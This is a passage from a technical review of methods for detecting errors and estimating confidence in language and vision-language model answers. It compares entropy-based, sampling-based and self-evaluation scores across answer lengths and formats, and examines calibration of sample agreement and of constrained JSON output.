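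For text of several tokens, recovering the lost signal takes a second run. Once the software draws a different token, all the later distributions change, so a developer can't get the temperature-1 scores by rescaling the stored ones. A one-token label has no earlier answer tokens that could differ, so a developer who has the raw logits can compute its entropy at any temperature without a second run.

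Semantic entropy has the opposite problem on labels because the samples agree too often. Ten samples formed an average of 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with 5.2 to 5.6 on the free-answer sets. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.85, all ten samples will match about one time in five. When they do, the semantic entropy is 0, even though the token entropy is 0.42.

Both the answer format and easy questions contribute to this collapse. *SeSE* (2025) reports that text models' answers to open questions usually fell into one or two groups on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models mostly answer correctly. In the harder SQuAD set, about 30% of the questions gave six or more groups. ScienceQA combines short labels with easy questions, of which the models answered 85% correctly.

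Semantic entropy is still useful despite the collapse. On ScienceQA it had an AUROC of 0.79, the same as token entropy at temperature 1. For example, if the entropy were 0 for 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the nonzero scores were in random order, the AUROC would still be 0.70, because the wrong answers with nonzero entropy would outrank most of the right ones. But the detector would give no warning for 40% of the errors.

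Kernel language entropy helps when samples partly agree. For each pair of samples, let $W_{ij}$ be the number of directions in which one entails the other: 0, 1 or 2. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$, and $L=D-W$. With the settings that Seifi and colleagues used,

$$K=\frac{e^{-0.3L}}{\operatorname{tr}\,e^{-0.3L}},\qquad \text{KLE}=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. They add up to 1 and play the part that group shares play in semantic entropy, but the groups can now overlap.

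Some samples dated the television service's launch to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. Semantic entropy counts these as two groups, because the date entails the year but not the reverse. With five samples of each, it gives 0.69. It would also give 0.69 if five samples had said 1998 and five had said 2005. Kernel language entropy gives 0.61 in the first case and 1.37 in the second. For ten samples, it ranges from 0.15, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when none are related.

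Seifi and colleagues report two MM-Vet errors for which semantic entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 and kernel language entropy is at its minimum of 0.15, though both scores come from the same ten samples. The token entropy at temperature 1 was 0, so the samples should have been identical, and semantic entropy's grouping step probably put each one in its own group. If this happened often, it inflated the count of 5.6 groups on MM-Vet and would explain part of kernel language entropy's lead on that benchmark, 0.81 against 0.71.

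In a long answer, no single token decides whether the answer is correct. Among a hundred tokens there is nearly always one where the model could just as well have written "shows" as "depicts", so the maximum entropy is high for right and wrong answers alike. Averaging over all tokens dilutes the few that matter. *U-Space* (2026) isolated this effect using Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and 24 short factual questions. It kept each answer fixed and inserted increasingly long counting sequences before it, and the averaged scores drifted toward the filler's score. *IUQ* (2026) reports that methods based on token probabilities weaken as generated text gets longer.

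A longer answer gives the model more to evaluate when it estimates P(true). Seifi and colleagues suggest that a one-word answer gives it little, and on MM-Vet the AUROC was only 0.63. Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because P(true) reached 0.77 on ScienceQA, where the answer was a single option number. A list of options may give the model something to compare the answer with.

The option to write "unknown" works best when the question depends on one fact and the format lets the model express doubt. Models used it on 17% of MM-Vet questions and 13% of FSVQA questions, but on only 5 to 6% of the multiple-choice questions.

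### The same questions, answered briefly and at length

The columns of the first table use different questions, so some of the difference between them may not be due to length. This problem is worst for the sentence column, which uses 200 questions from one benchmark that appshows up in no other column. Each model made about 60 errors on these questions, so the standard error of a single model's AUROC near 0.72 is roughly 0.04. Seifi and colleagues report variation of at most 0.01, but this reflects only repeated runs with different random seeds.

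MM-Vet and MM-Vet Long allow a fairer comparison because they use the same 218 questions and images and differ only in the instruction. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 55.4% for short answers and 54.6% for long ones.

| Detector | AUROC, short → long | Coverage at 20% risk, short → long |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain token, temperature 1 | 0.74 → 0.57 | 0.38 → 0.06 |
| P(true) | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.25 → 0.34 |
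| Semantic entropy | 0.71 → 0.72 | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.49 → 0.30 |

The model's "unknown" replies also stopped being useful for detecting errors. Their AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as the instruction to answer in detail cut the share of such replies from 17% to 3%.

Token entropy detects errors better than P(true) on short answers and worse on long ones, which is strong evidence that the choice between them should depend on answer length. A developer who can make only one extra run gets about the same result with either format, 0.74 using token entropy on short answers or 0.73 using P(true) on long ones. With ten samples, kernel language entropy has the highest AUROC at both lengths, but the short format is better because the best available coverage is 0.49, compared with 0.34 for long answers. On these questions, asking for detail did not improve average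 accuracy, and it made errors harder to screen out.

Although the averages are nearly equal, accuracy changed considerably for some models. The software cut every answer off at 170 tokens, and the three Qwen3-VL models reached that limit on almost all long-form prompts. Their accuracy fell by 8 to 9 points, while that of Qwen2-VL-7B rose by 11. The two formats therefore didn't produce the same errors, and some errors in the long format may come from answers that were cut off. Truncation is unlikely to explain why token entropy failed, however, because token entropy's AUROC still dropped from 0.86 to 0.68 with InternVL2-2B, whose accuracy rose.

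### Taking away the options

A label is shorter than a sentence, and it is also usually chosen from a list of options. To separate these two differences, Seifi and colleagues reran ScienceQA and MMMU without the options, so the models had to produce the answers themselves, still in a few words.

| Detector | AUROC with options | AUROC without options |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain token, temperature 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
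| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| P(true) | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Writing "unknown" | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The same three detectors score highest in both formats, within 0.03 of one another. Seifi and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on answer length, not on the multiple-choice format itself.

Without the options, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% and the coverage of token entropy fell from 0.55 to 0.23, even though its AUROC rose. The AUROC may have risen because lucky guesses became rarer. With three options, a model that has no idea is right a third of the time, and each lucky guess counts against a detector that correctly flagged the model as uncertain.

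In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) tested four open models that answer questions about recordings. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the first token detected errors with an AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for the entropy of ten sampled answers, and it needed no extra run. When they removed the options from four of their five benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy and the entropy of the most uncertain token then performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.694.

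On those four benchmarks, the token score was 0.744 and the sampling score 0.714 with multiple-choice options, and the two were level without them. In the image study, removing the options moved the sampling score from 0.02 behind the token score to 0.01 ahead. Both changes favour sampling by about 0.03. Lengthening the answers on MM-Vet favoured semantic entropy over token entropy by 0.18, six times as much. The audio results therefore fit the claim that length matters more than options, though they also show that options have a small effect of their own.

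These results can't settle the question, because Grace and Wang didn't hold length fixed. A free answer is longer than an option letter, and this seems to have mattered. Without options, the entropy of the first token averaged 0.679, below that of the most uncertain token, so some of the signal had moved to later tokens. Grace and Wang also had to drop questions that made no sense without their options, including 1,181 of the 5,000 in one benchmark. AUROC fell in their study, whereas it had risen with images, so we shouldn't expect free answers to make errors easier to detect in general.

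Self-evaluation was weak in both formats. When Grace and Wang asked a model whether the audio supported its answer, the AUROC was 0.596 with options and 0.549 without. This small drop is consistent with the small decline in P(true) in the image study.

Both studies also suggest that listing options makes models less likely to express doubt. AQUA-Bench, one of the audio benchmarks, includes questions whose answers are not in the recording. Removing the options raised accuracy on this benchmark from 49.9% to 59.4%, because the models could more easily respond that there was no answer.

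### Small models whose token scores look certain

*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The study tested seven pairs of text models, each with one small model (roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer) and one larger model, on five benchmarks of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and benchmark, the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers.

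On one question whose answer was B, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote "D" with a token entropy of 0, but five repeated samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which is a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. That exceeded the threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a model with 3 billion parameters, which answered correctly. Passing on uncertain questions gave the best accuracy in 13 of the 35 combinations, while the small model's ordinary answer was best in 11.

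The two measurements can't both describe the same distribution. If "D" had a probability of 0.999, the chance of drawing another letter in three of five samples would be about one in 100 million. Some difference in the prompts, the decoding settings or how the software extracted the answers must explain part of the gap. Llama-3.2-1B's score of 0% on WinoGrande is a further reason to suspect the extraction, because every question there has two options and guessing would give 50%.

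The study used 20 to 50 questions per combination, so it is better treated as a warning than as a measurement. A developer who sees a token entropy of 0 should check which distribution the software used. Small model size alone doesn't remove the signal. In the image study, the four models with 2 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.68 for token entropy at temperature 1, about the same as the largest models.

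Sampling also failed for one model, Gemma3-1B. It gave the same wrong answers every time, so its semantic entropy stayed near zero and gave the system no signal to pass its questions on.

### Choosing the detector by word count

Seifi and colleagues turned their results into a simple rule, which they call a length-aware router. It counts the words in the answer the model has just written:

- Up to 5 words: use the most uncertain token from a second run at temperature 1.
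- From 6 to 60 words: use P(true).
- More than 60 words: also use P(true), with a separate threshold.

Each range has its own threshold and map from raw scores to error probabilities. Both come from a calibration set of up to 60 graded questions per benchmark. The maps are necessary because the system ranks all the answers on one scale, and an entropy of 0.4 doesn't mean the same thing as a P(true) of 0.4.

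In an optional third run, the model gets the question again, with an instruction to write "unknown" if it can't answer confidently. If it writes "unknown", the router gives the original answer an error probability of 1, whatever the other score was.

| Method | Model runs | AUROC | Coverage at 20% risk | Correct accept-or-flag decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 70.2% |
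| Router | 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 72.1% |
| Router with the "unknown" run | 3 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 74.6% |

The router matches the best single detector with less than a fifth of the compute. Using semantic entropy or kernel language entropy for the longest answers raised the number of runs to five or six with almost no effect on AUROC. The third run raised AUROC by 0.05 but did not change average coverage. Coverage depends on the order of the answers that look safest, so most of the errors the third run caught were probably in answers the system would have withheld anyway.

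Some of the router's advantage comes from having three thresholds. With one threshold for all lengths, P(true) made the right decision on 64.3% of ScienceQA answers, despite an AUROC of 0.77. Accepting every answer would have been right 84.9% of the time.

Thresholds also transfer badly between text tasks. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds to catch a chosen share of errors and measured how far the actual share was from that target. For P(true) with Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, the average gap was 0.035 when the threshold was calibrated on trivia and 0.255 when it was calibrated on mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was steadier, with gaps of 0.035 and 0.073. A developer who changes the answer format should therefore expect to recalibrate, even with the same detector.

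The router's scores may be slightly inflated because Seifi and colleagues drew the calibration questions from the same benchmarks and then scored each method on the full sets. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, so all of them could have been used for both calibration and scoring. The single detectors had the same advantage, but the router has more thresholds to fit, so it may have benefited more.

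### How many questions a system could answer

Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of questions right and the system may deliver answers with an error rate of at most $r$. A perfect detector would let it deliver every right answer, plus a share $w$ of wrong ones for as long as $w/(a+w)\le r$. Solving for the largest $w$ gives $w=ar/(1-r)$, so

$$\text{highest possible coverage}=a+\frac{ar}{1-r}=\frac{a}{1-r}$$

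up to a limit of 1. No detector can exceed this ceiling, however good it is. The table compares it with the best single detector at each length, for an error limit of 20%.

| Answers | Accuracy | Ceiling | Best coverage | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or short answer | 62.0% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | 0.65 | 76% |
| Long answer | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.36 | 52% |

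Seifi and colleagues conclude from this gap that no method is ready for safe deployment. An error limit of 20% is already loose, since it allows one in five delivered answers to be wrong. Even at that limit, a system using the best single detector would have to withhold between 35% and 64% of its answers. The router did no better than 0.49, 0.68 and 0.36.

The gap comes from confident errors, which no detector ranked high enough. Recalibration doesn't close the gap. It left the detectors with calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.13, about the same as with a rule that predicts the average error rate for every answer.

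Coverage depends heavily on the model, which is hard to see from the averages. For token entropy at temperature 1, the short-answer average of 0.49 combines 0.95 on ScienceQA, 0.38 on MM-Vet and 0.15 on MMMU. Many of the models were already within the error limit on ScienceQA, so almost any detector would suffice there. Average coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across the twelve models, a wider range than across detectors, so using a more accurate model is often the surest way to raise it. AUROC varied more with the detector than with the model, so a better detector is the way to improve the ranking.

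### Other models and other ways of grading

All of the models in the image study have open weights, and its router needs token probabilities. On long answers, self-evaluation with P(true) had an AUROC of 0.69 for models with 2 billion parameters and 0.76 for those with 26 billion or more. In the larger group, it beat kernel language entropy (0.72) with a fraction of the computation. Larger models may follow the same trend, so P(true) may already be the better choice for long text from large models that expose their probabilities.

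The weak results for stated confidence may not carry over to newer text models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested four models that reasoned before answering, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three sets of open questions. Simply asking for a confidence figure gave an average AUROC of 0.72. Asking instead for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1 raised it to 0.77, close to the 0.78 of kernel language entropy with five samples. No method was best in every setting. Wang and Zhang didn't vary answer length, so their results don't show whether the ordering by length holds for such models.

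The grading is a more basic limit, and it affects long answers most. GPT-4o gave each response a single mark. This avoids the length bias of word-overlap scores, but an invented detail, an omission and an overcautious refusal could all count as the same wrong answer, and one false claim could fail an otherwise correct description. A detector that detected only that claim might get no credit if its score for the whole response stayed low. Bakman and colleagues avoided this by splitting long answers into claims and scoring each one, but the 19 detectors they adapted this way were still less effective than on short trivia questions.

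## Using agreement between samples as a confidence score

The router that Seifi and colleagues built needs graded questions to turn its raw scores into probabilities. Agreement between samples already looks like a probability, but if 8 of 10 sampled answers name the same city, the chance that the city is right isn't necessarily 80%.

Agreement between samples is an accurate confidence score for some models and formats, but it can also be far off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, describes a test by Ding (2026) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Where more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. This figure is rough because the samples came from students on a graduate course who didn't record the exact model version. Ding also found that shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions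 cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some samples had been agreeing on a position in the list rather than on an answer.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when the share of agreeing samples should match the share of correct answers, and tests it on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### Turning sampled text into a classifier

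The theory starts with a collapsing function $B$, which maps a question $x$ and an output $z$ to one of $K$ meaning classes, like the groups in semantic entropy. For mathematics problems answered with a number or with reasoning, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer by pattern matching. A second language model shortens most other outputs to their core answers and, on factual questions, also decides which answers match.

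The probability of a class is the total probability of all the texts in it:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

This turns the language model into an ordinary classifier. Its prediction is the most probable class, $k^*$, and its confidence is $\pi_x(k^*)$, which the share of samples in the largest group estimates. If $y$ is the reference answer, the classifier is calibrated when, for every confidence $c$,

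$$P\big(B_x(y)=k^*\ \big|\ \pi_x(k^*)=c\big)=c$$

So among the questions on which 80% of samples agree, the shared answer must be right 80% of the time. This rate applies to the set of questions as a whole and doesn't show which of the shared answers are wrong.

The confidence score also applies only to the most common answer. If a calibrated model's samples split 80 to 20 between two answers, the majority answer is right 80% of the time, but a sample chosen at random is right at most $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. The definition of calibration also doesn't require the second most common answer to be right as often as its vote share implies. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) illustrates a stricter standard, which requires this of every option, with vote shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Nakkiran and colleagues consider that standard too strong to expect of a language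 model.

Small samples also inflate agreement. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, ten samples will rarely split five to five, and the larger group will contain 62% of them on average. With 50 samples the figure is 56%. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this inflation by choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in a second batch. In the example above, that share averages 50%. The corrected score can be too low, because the first batch sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most likely one. The paper tested five commercial models on three sets of open questions, and in the large majority of model and question-set pairings, the second-batch share had a lower calibration error than stated confidence.

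### Why training on tokens might calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text and does not involve meaning classes or agreement between samples. Nakkiran and colleagues argue in three steps that it can still produce calibration.

First, a miscalibrated model could reduce its training loss with a simple change. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers share a meaning, the shared answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every text in the top class by 0.643, then rescale so that all probabilities add up to 1. The top class falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and the average loss falls by

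$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023\ \text{nats per question}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over its meaning classes if and only if no adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of the top class according to its confidence can reduce the loss. They also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

Second, we must assume that pretraining has already made any improvement that is easy to learn. Earlier theory partly supports this by showing that training a slightly larger network removes the improvements a small network could have represented. The assumption also holds only if the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA as a likely exception, which makes sense because a model that repeats a common misconception may be predicting its training text well.

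Third, the adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answer class before it has written the answer. The model can't rescale whole texts, since it produces one token at a time. Let $r$ be the multiplier for the top class, here 0.643, and let $g_i$ be the probability that a text beginning with the tokens so far will end up in that class. Then the adjusted probability of the next token is

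$$\tilde p(z_i\mid z_{<i},x)\ \propto\ p(z_i\mid z_{<i},x)\,\big[1+(r-1)\,g_i\big]$$

Suppose the top class for the question about Australia is Sydney, at 0.7. If the first token is "Sydney", $g_i$ is 1 and the multiplier is 0.643. If it is "Canberra", $g_i$ is 0 and the multiplier is 1. If it is "The", the sentence could still name either city, so $g_i$ is about 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. To apply the 0.75 multiplier, the network has to compute at the first word how its sentence will probably end, but not which city is correct.

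Both the formula and the existence of a small circuit that can apply it, given the values of $g_i$, are proved. The claim that training will find such a circuit is a conjecture, so the whole chain is a well-motivated hypothesis supported mainly by experiments.

### Three styles, four datasets and more than 650 tests

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They included both base models, which have only been pretrained, and instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples showing the model whether to answer with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought reasoning (mathematics only). They sampled 50 answers per question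 at temperature 1, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset.

Only base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models below a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration error showed no relation to accuracy. Whether the models answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, because different wordings of the same answer fall into the same class.

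Results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct show how large the gaps are. The figures are calibration errors, calculated by smoothing over neighbouring confidences instead of grouping them into bins.

| Qwen3 | Base, word | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
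| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

For tuned models answering in one word, the errors were 0.94 to 0.95. Errors that large would mean nearly all samples agreed and nearly all the shared answers were wrong, which is more likely due to a fault in extracting the answers than to the models' confidence.

The tuned models have a much lower calibration error when they answer with reasoning than when they answer in a sentence, but this doesn't establish that reasoning makes agreement more informative. A model whose samples always agree has a calibration error of 1 minus its accuracy. If reasoning raises that model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 0.50 to 0.10, even though the agreement still carries no information. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang et al., 2026) concludes for this reason that comparisons of calibration between models have to account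 for accuracy. The same applies to comparisons between formats.

### Why reasoning breaks the link

A model that answers a mathematics problem in one word must choose its answer immediately, so its answer distribution is available at the first token. With reasoning, the answer may depend on ten lines of arithmetic that the model hasn't written yet. This extra computation makes reasoning useful, but it also makes the early values of $g_i$ hard to compute. The adjustment is then no longer easy to learn, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration.

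The theory doesn't predict whether agreement will be overconfident or underconfident, and for base models it was underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest share of the samples. If 60% of the reasoning chains reach the right number and the rest reach various wrong ones, the vote is correct and the agreement is 0.6. A developer who read that as a 60% chance of being right would discard correct answers. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Althoubi found that switching reasoning on made the wrong answers of tuned Qwen3 models match more often.

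Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained those weights to produce the model's own final answers to GSM8K problems straight from the question, without the reasoning. The original model was well calibrated where this worked well and poorly calibrated where it didn't. The test covers 15 combinations of model and style, all within one model family, and most of the contrast is between reasoning and the other two styles, so anything else peculiar to reasoning could produce the same pattern. The smallest model, at 0.5 billion parameters, provides stronger evidence because it couldn't predict its own answers well when it wrote sentences, and it was poorly calibrated in that style too.

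### Instruction tuning limits what the format can do

Most developers deploy instruction-tuned models, and no answer style was reliably calibrated for these models. Asking for a word instead of a paragraph may make agreement easier to compute, but it won't ensure that an answer given in 8 out of 10 samples has an 80% chance of being correct.

The theory offers a reason, since it applies to training with cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining, which penalises a model for giving probabilities that don't match the data. Training that rewards preferred answers has no such penalty, and a model can often get more reward by always giving its best answer. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations with cross-entropy, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of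 better and worse answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This comparison is useful because base and tuned models usually differ in their prompts as well. In the main experiment, tuned models received the worked examples as a chat with explicit format instructions, while base models received plain text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format itself causes the miscalibration, since earlier studies had tested tuned models only in that format. Both fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B are chat models, so the difference between them points to the training, though this is only one family of models. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame instruction tuning in general. This result doesn't support such a broad claim, because fine-tuning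 on example conversations is also instruction tuning.

Evidence from other confidence measures is mixed. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that token probabilities in tuned models often cluster near 1, while those in base models vary more. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), tuning worsened calibration in five of eight model pairs and improved it in three. With Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066. That study used an approximate confidence for free text rather than sample agreement, so its results don't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. They are still a good reason to measure the calibration of the model in use before assuming that tuning has made it overconfident.

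### Rescaling agreement with graded answers

Miscalibrated agreement can still rank answers well, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an example with stated confidence instead of agreement. On 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a model put its chance of success at 62% on average and solved 10% of them, yet its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

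A developer can correct the values using questions with known answers. Suppose a tuned model answers 1,000 such questions in sentences, ten times each, with these results.

| Samples in the largest group | Questions | Mean agreement | Majority answers that are right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 1.00 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 8 or 9 | 200 | 0.85 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 6 or 7 | 150 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.40 |
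| 5 or fewer | 150 | 0.40 | 30 | 0.20 |

The new confidence is the share of right answers in the row. When 8 of 10 samples agree on a new question, the system reports 55% and not 80%. Weighting the gap in each row by its number of questions gives the calibration error before rescaling:

$$0.5(0.20)+0.2(0.30)+0.15(0.25)+0.15(0.20)\approx 0.23$$

Afterwards it is 0 on these questions by construction, so the developer has to check it on other questions. The new values are also estimates. The 0.55 in the second row is based on 200 questions, so it is uncertain by about ±0.07.

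If every answer in a row counts as tied, the AUROC is 0.75 before and after. Coverage doesn't improve either. With a 20% error limit, the system can give only the unanimous answers, so coverage is 0.50. With a 10% limit it can give none, because 100 of the 500 unanimous answers are wrong and have the same score as the 400 right ones. The developer does gain an accurate estimate of how often unanimous answers are right, whereas the raw score implied that they were never wrong.

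Each format needs its own table. For a base model that reasons about school mathematics, 6 agreeing samples out of 10 might need to map to a confidence of 0.95, while the table above maps the same agreement to 0.40. The number of samples and the temperature must also stay fixed. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* investigates adjusting agreement by changing the temperature instead. Unlike using a table, this changes the samples themselves, so it can change the ranking.

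In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) rescale the shares of all the answer classes together, again using held-out data. This can change which answer the system should deliver. If a model rates a text's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and tends to rate too low, the rescaled shares may favour a 4 where the samples favoured a 3. Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss after rescaling consistently improved quality in their tests. They also warn that calibration doesn't help identify individual errors, which fits the unchanged AUROC in the earlier example.

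Some methods try to avoid needing graded answers. *BaseCal* (2026) describes one, DACA, which adjusts a tuned model's token probabilities to resemble those of its base model. DACA requires both models to produce the same top token, which is very rare in free text, so it is mostly limited to multiple-choice questions. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the training, rewarding the model for both the correctness of its answers and their consistency across samples.

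Rescaling agreement cannot separate the 100 unanimous wrong answers from the 400 right ones, but samples from other models can help. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) replaced ten samples from one model with two from each of five models of similar size, and measured how much the other models' answers differed from the first model's. Across ten tasks, this detected errors better than agreement among one model's samples. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the other models disagreed significantly more when the answer was wrong. Disagreement between models was most informative on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

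## Reading confidence from JSON and other structured output

Measuring agreement between answers requires several samples, but a program that requests a JSON object usually gets only one. Using the token probabilities in that object is then the way to look for errors that takes the least compute. However, the software that guarantees valid JSON also changes those probabilities, and many of the tokens in the object aren't part of the answer.

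### What constrained decoding does to a probability

Constrained decoding, as Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe it in *JSONSchemaBench*, enforces a format while the model writes. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format allows next and builds a mask that blocks the rest. The model computes its probabilities as usual. The software then sets the blocked tokens' probabilities to zero, rescales the others to add up to 1, and draws a token. According to *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026), a correct mask blocks exactly those tokens that can't lead to a complete valid output.

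If $p(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$q(v)=\frac{p(v)}{Z}\ \text{ for } v\in A,\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}p(u)$$

and zero for every other token. $Z$ is the probability mass that the mask keeps, and $1-Z$ is the mass it removes.

Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and compare two questions.

| | "yes" | "no" | Everything else | "yes" after rescaling | "no" after rescaling | Mass removed |
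|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Question 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Without the mask, the model would almost certainly have answered question 1 with something else, perhaps "unclear". After rescaling, it looks fairly sure of "yes", and a detector that reads only the rescaled probabilities can't tell the two questions apart. It could if the software also recorded the removed probability mass, which is one extra number per step that the software can calculate before it applies the mask. This is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been tested.

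The distortion can build up over several tokens. Suppose a model writes five binary digits at random, and the format allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. These 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a case like this to show that step-by-step masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the other four. The mask keeps half the probability at each of those four steps, so multiplying 1/2 by $(1/2)^4$ recovers 1/32, the string's probability without the mask.

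### When removed mass is only about format

The mask removes the probability a model assigned to any output the format doesn't allow. If that probability was on "unclear", its removal hides a warning that the answer may be wrong. But it may have been on harmless variations, such as "Yes" with a capital letter or an opening like "The answer is".

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that unrescaled label probabilities depended more on how well the model had understood the task than on its general uncertainty, which the paper had hypothesized they might express. Dividing them by the total for all labels greatly improved calibration. Karmakar and Chatterjee's result for Mistral-7B is consistent with this. The probability mass on blocked tokens should therefore be a second signal with its own threshold for each format, not a factor that multiplies the confidence.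 Logging the most probable blocked token also helps, because a blocked "unclear" calls for a different response than a blocked "Yes".

Dmitriev and Liba (2026), in *Native Association*, read confidence without the mask in a working system. Their model takes a frame from a sports broadcast and writes a structured record of each player, including the jersey number. After constrained generation, they run the finished record through the model again with the mask off, which adds about 10% to the generation time. The unmasked probability of the jersey number detected errors with an AUROC of 0.879. Keeping only the more confident half of the readings raised precision from 0.71 to 0.96.

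Dmitriev and Liba didn't compute a masked score for the same field, so their result doesn't show how much unmasking helped. Unmasking doesn't make every field informative, since the unmasked probability of the box coordinates had an AUROC of only 0.507. When they switched the grammar off during generation, the model repeated a start token on every frame until it reached the length limit. The mask must therefore have blocked the model's most probable token at that position every time, whether the record was right or wrong, so a large amount of probability removed there would be of little use for detecting errors.

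### Brackets, field names and values

When the format allows only one token, that token's rescaled probability is 1, whatever the model preferred. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice a mask leaves the model by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. A fixed string scores 0 because each step allows only one token, so the number of allowed tokens also shows which positions left the model no choice.

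These positions reduce the effect of an uncertain token on any average. The earlier ten-token JSON answer, with one uncertain token at 0.6, had a geometric mean of 0.95. With the same uncertain token in a 40-token object, the mean would be 0.99. A developer who adds a few fields to the schema would see confidence rise with no change in the answer. The score should come only from the value's tokens.

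The problem also arises without a mask, because models learn the syntax so well. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on function calls, which are structured requests that tell another program what to run. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for free-form answers to factual questions. This average was the most overconfident of the scores they checked for calibration.

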